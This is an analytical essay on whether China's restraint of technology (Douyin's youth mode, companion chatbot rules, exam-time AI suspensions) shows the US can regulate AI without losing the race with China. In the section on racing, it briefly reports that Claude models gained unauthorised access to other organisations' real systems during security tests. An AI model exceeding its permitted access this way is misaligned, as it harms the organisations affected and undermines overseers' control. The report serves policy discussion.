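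The rival explanation is that ByteDance does what the government in each market demands and otherwise tries to keep people watching. The history of youth mode mostly fits this explanation. Douyin and its competitor Kuaishou launched it together in 2019 at the Chinese regulator's request, and other Chinese video platforms soon followed. These companies can't all have been keeping a good version for China and exporting a bad one. No government abroad was asking ByteDance for a 40-minute limit.

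Chinese law alone doesn't explain the difference. When ByteDance made Douyin's limit automatic for verified under-14s in 2021, it went further than the law required, and it did not do the same abroad. The most likely reason is political pressure. China had a new child protection law and was tightening its limits on gaming that year, so a large company could guess that more rules were coming. The public evidence doesn't rule out that ByteDance's managers simply cared more about Chinese children than about children abroad.

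ByteDance's records from 2019 to 2021 would be the best evidence for deciding between the explanations. If managers considered offering youth mode abroad and rejected it because it would reduce viewing time, the motive was commercial. An instruction from Chinese officials, or any discussion of the effect on foreign societies, would support the export claim. The passages reporters have published from Kentucky's complaint are about growth, retention and public relations, including a 2021 presentation's reference to an "arms race for attention". They only modestly favour the commercial explanation, because the states were investigating consumer protection and had little reason to look for orders from Beijing.

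If TikTok's aim were to harm foreign children, we would expect it to resist child protection laws harder than Meta or YouTube, which have the same commercial reasons to resist. Australia's regulator is investigating all three together. If TikTok's American feed stays just as absorbing under the joint venture's new majority owners, that can be explained without a Chinese plan.

For now the commercial explanation is the stronger one, and Harris seems to agree, judging by what he told Hugh Hewitt in 2023.

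### The same contrast as a case for a ban

Others have used Harris's comparison to reach the conclusion he rejects. Mike Gallagher, a Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China, argued in The Free Press in November 2023 that ByteDance and the Communist Party had decided to give Chinese children spinach and American children digital fentanyl. He wanted TikTok banned, and the following year he co-sponsored the law that required ByteDance to sell the American app or see it shut down.

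Gallagher's argument depends on intent. If a hostile government is deliberately poisoning children, it makes sense to remove its control over the app. But most of the public debate rested on other grounds. Pew Research Center found that Americans who supported a ban tended to cite data security and Chinese ownership, while opponents worried mainly about free speech. Support for a ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 34% two years later.

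Those security concerns may justify a forced sale whatever ByteDance intended, and Harris shares some of them. But a sale would not stop a 12-year-old from using TikTok after 10pm. If the apps differ because China regulated and other countries did not, the remedy is a rule that also covers Instagram and YouTube, because an American owner has the same reasons as ByteDance to keep children watching.

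## Whether the contrast shows that AI can be regulated without losing to China

Harris makes his case in conversation and has never laid it out step by step. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. China restrains technology at home, as with children's time on Douyin. Harris states this.
2. The restraint has not cost China the competition with the United States, and may have helped. Harris implies this but doesn't argue for it.
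3. The winner will be the country that best governs a technology's effects on its society. Harris states this. He told Bartlett that the race is over "who can better govern that technology's impact on society", in The Singju Post's transcript.
4. AI is enough like social media for the lesson to carry over. Harris mostly assumes this, though he does call social media humanity's first contact with AI.

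He concludes that the United States need not deregulate AI in order to compete.

How much Harris has to prove depends on whom he is answering. In StationLM's transcript of his conversation with Rose-Stockwell, he describes opponents who reject "anything that risks slowing us down at all". A single harmless rule would refute them, but the best-known Americans who worry about losing to China hold a less extreme view.

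### The case for racing

In September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter regulation. Trump replied that the United States was "leading China in AI", that he wanted to keep it that way, and that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety, and that it would be a "national security threat" for the United States to lose its lead in AI. Both men also said they wanted guardrails. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development, but only so far as American companies kept their lead over China. These statements come from *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that disapproves of all three men but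 takes their statements from Reuters and Axios.

The disagreement is therefore about how much of its lead America can give up for safety. People who want to give up little can point to the newest models. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that it could open new ways of causing severe harm. If a hostile government got such a model first, it might break into American hospitals and power stations, and healthier screen habits among American teenagers would not protect against that.

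Harris has made this argument himself, telling Rose-Stockwell that fear of a rival with an army of AI hackers is alone enough to make a developer race. He answers that developers who race cut corners and end up with systems they can't control. Some evidence supports him. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The incidents are a good reason to be careful, but they don't show that a careful country would keep its lead.

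### What China restrains

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said so when Harris interviewed him and Selina Xu for the Center for Humane Technology. Most of the requirements he meant concern political control of content, though he said they were starting to cover other areas.

China brought in rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022, on deepfakes and other synthetic media in January 2023, and on generative AI in August 2023. Companies that offer generative models to the Chinese public have duties concerning training data, the content their models produce and users' complaints. Companies also have some influence on the rules. Sheehan traced the official term for synthetic media, "deep synthesis", to Tencent, which had promoted it because it sounded better than "deepfakes".

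The closest Chinese parallel to youth mode is a set of rules on companion chatbots, which took effect on 15 July 2026, as Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reported. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out what providers must do:

- They may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to anyone under 18.
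- Children under 14 need a parent's consent for other companion services.
- Users identified as minors get only a minor mode, with time limits and periodic reminders that the companion isn't real.
- Parents can see summaries of a child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.
- Providers must not foster emotional dependence in users of any age, and must contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user seems suicidal.

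A company must also submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone has been harmed, but the authorities can also order a company to stop the service.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the draft, released in the last days of 2025, a significant step beyond content control, but warned that its effect would depend on whether it covered a few companion apps or nearly every chatbot. The final version is narrow. It exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, so long as the service doesn't offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins thinks it also excludes products a company uses only internally, or for research and development.

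One other measure regulates AI development more directly. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by the law firm Han Kun, describes ethics review rules that ten government departments issued in spring 2026. Organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some projects that could affect people's behaviour, emotions or health need outside expert review. These requirements are still far from a limit on how capable a model may be.

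### The exam-time suspension

Harris's other favourite example is the suspension of AI tools in China during what he calls final exam week. The exam is actually the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, which about 13.4 million students took in 2025.

The companies switched off very little. Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition only during exam hours from 7 to 10 June 2025, according to Ding (2025), in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still recognised photos, but refused to answer questions about a photographed test paper. The restrictions applied to everyone, and Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reported that they affected some university students too. They were also incomplete, since Jiang (2025), in *AI Silenced for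 Gaokao in China... But There's a Catch*, found that DeepSeek refused exam-style questions in Chinese but answered similar ones in English.

The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reported that the companies planned to do the same in June 2026, blocking exam features only while students were sitting papers and still answering everyday questions. It isn't clear that the government ordered this. Less than two weeks before the exam, Doubao's customer service said that official notices had not yet arrived, and Baidu said it had received no directive, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026). Doubao still planned to suspend photo-based answers. As with Douyin's 40-minute limit, ByteDance seems to have acted on what it expected officials to want.

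The suspension is a sensible measure against cheating, and it shows that rival companies can all turn off a feature at once. We can learn little from it about competition, because turning off homework help for a few hours does a company almost no harm.

Harris is therefore right that China restrains technology at home. The companion rules are better evidence for his case than Douyin because they concern AI itself. But nearly all of this restraint applies to products the public uses, and China has not told DeepSeek to stop building stronger models.

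### What the restraint has cost

Some of China's restraint was expensive. Between late 2020 and 2022, regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba for abusing its market power, and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Douyin introduced its automatic 40-minute limit in the middle of this crackdown.

Any claim that Chinese restraint did no economic harm has to account for the fall in venture capital. Sheehan told Harris that China's venture capital industry "basically collapsed" around 2022. He blamed the pandemic, the crackdown and disappointing returns on earlier investments, without saying how much each contributed. He said investment had fallen every year since 2021, even in AI. Large companies such as Tencent and Alibaba could pay for AI out of their own profits, and DeepSeek had funding from a trading business, but start-ups were short of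 money.

Harris could fairly reply that he isn't recommending a crackdown. A screen-time rule for 12-year-olds slightly reduces ByteDance's viewing, while a sudden campaign against the whole industry frightens investors because they can't tell which company is next. An American law passed after public debate, with a set start date, would be more like the screen-time rule. But if Harris sets aside the harm done by China's crackdown, he can count only the benefits of its narrow rules, and nobody has shown that those rules made China more competitive.

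The companion rules protect children from manipulative chatbots, but they also impose censorship. They ban "historical nihilism", roughly the questioning of the Party's version of history, and require training data to fit socialist core values. Chinese developers have to do all this filtering, yet Harris said in the same episode that DeepSeek's January 2025 model was nearly on par with the best American models. If Chinese companies can get that close under such rules, the lighter ones Harris wants are unlikely to cripple OpenAI.

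I think that is the best thing to be said for the idea that regulation is affordable, but it is far from proof.

 China also lacks advanced chips, investment and government money, so we can't tell how far ahead its developers would be without the rules.

Censorship also makes it hard to judge whether China is governing technology well. Harris said in 2023 that social media had left American society incoherent. Chinese society may look more coherent partly because the government hides its problems. Xu mentioned that officials stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate after it rose above 20%. Sheehan mentioned that facial recognition spread everywhere along with convenient phone services. Harris doesn't want to copy those methods, but he needs some way to tell whether a society is governed well or only made to look that way.

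### Whether governing well is enough to win

Bartlett objected that a country has to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it can govern it. Harris replied that a country might not need to build AGI at all. It could use narrower AI in schools, farms, factories and government offices, and grow stronger without building AI it can't control or replacing workers faster than it can retrain them. His model was China, where BYD was making cheap electric cars and beating its foreign competitors.

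Xu and Sheehan largely support this picture of China's aims. The government's main AI strategy, AI Plus, is a plan to use AI in manufacturing, health care, science and public services. Xu pointed out that it never mentions AGI. "They aren't trying to build AGI. They're trying to make a profit," she said. Sheehan added that Beijing tells local officials to subsidise useful applications in their own areas, and doesn't pool the country's computing power for DeepSeek.

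Both of them qualified this. DeepSeek's founder does believe in AGI, and Sheehan would not rule out a secret project in a bunker in western China. He thought it unlikely because China is short of advanced chips. The United States has banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and despite smuggling, Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American developers. China's government is also urging officials across the country to use chips in hospitals and factories, which it would not do if it were saving them for a secret project.

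The same shortage weakens Harris's use of the example. If China concentrates on applications because it can't get enough chips, it hasn't chosen restraint, and it might change course once it has enough. American export controls would then deserve much of the credit for the American lead. Xu and Sheehan's comments also date from December 2025, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership can be sure what it wants now.

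Their evidence still supports Harris's case more than the Douyin example does. If China isn't racing to build AGI, America can slow down at less risk than Trump or Johnson suggests, whether or not Douyin has a youth mode.

### Two claims from 2023

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin said that China was keeping large language models from its public because it couldn't control them. That was broadly right in March 2023, but it stopped being true within six months. China's generative AI rules took effect on 15 August 2023 and gave companies a legal way to release products to the public, and Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone on 31 August. The government had held products back only until it had rules, which is a fair precedent for a short delay in releasing a product but not for keeping it off the market.

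They also said that slower American releases would slow China down, because Chinese developers learned from American models. This claim has held up better. One way to learn from a stronger model is distillation, or training a new model on its outputs. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, though it isn't clear how much this contributed to DeepSeek's progress.

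If distillation helps Chinese companies a lot, holding back a model denies them something valuable, because they can't train on its answers. But American companies would lose revenue while they waited, and Chinese developers could keep using older American models and their own country's open ones. Raskin mentioned two cheaper remedies in 2023, according to The Singju Post. Developers could check who their customers are before giving them access to a model, and the law could make developers liable if a model leaked.

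### A time limit and a training delay

Suppose Congress is considering two bills. One limits under-16s to an hour a day with companion chatbots. The other bars American companies from training a more capable frontier model for six months. Suppose also, for illustration, that American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones.

The time limit leaves the lead at about eight months. It has a drawback, because AI companies turn heavy use into revenue, investment and training data, as Harris pointed out to Rose-Stockwell. But engineers can keep building models, and the armed forces can keep using them. China has already done something very similar with Douyin and now with companion chatbots, with no visible damage to its AI industry. Douyin also shows that many children would use a parent's account, so the bill would need a good way of checking ages. American states have begun to legislate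 on companion chatbots too. Xin Yanyan (2026) of Fudan University compares the Chinese draft on companions with laws in New York and California, and finds that the American laws are mainly meant to prevent extreme harm such as suicide.

How a six-month training delay would affect the American lead depends on what China does in the meantime. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead falls from eight months to two. If half their progress comes from copying new American models, they make only three months' progress during the delay, and the lead falls to five months. If China also agrees to stop and keeps its word, the lead stays at eight months.

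Douyin's youth mode doesn't show which of these would happen. When ByteDance limited children to 40 minutes, no foreign rival gained a more powerful technology, and a children's video feed is far from central to a country's economy. Harris himself told Bartlett that agreements get harder the more central a technology is to a country's economy, and that AI is harder to agree on than fossil fuels because it also brings scientific and military power.

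Harris cites more relevant precedents for a training delay: the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, and the understanding between the American and Chinese governments that AI should stay out of nuclear command. He also suggests monitoring the world's supply of advanced chips, as inspectors monitor uranium. Sheehan thinks a binding agreement is unrealistic for now because the two countries' security establishments distrust each other too deeply. He expects each country to regulate AI for its own reasons, and suggests that they share what they learn about controlling it, which would not require them to trust each other.
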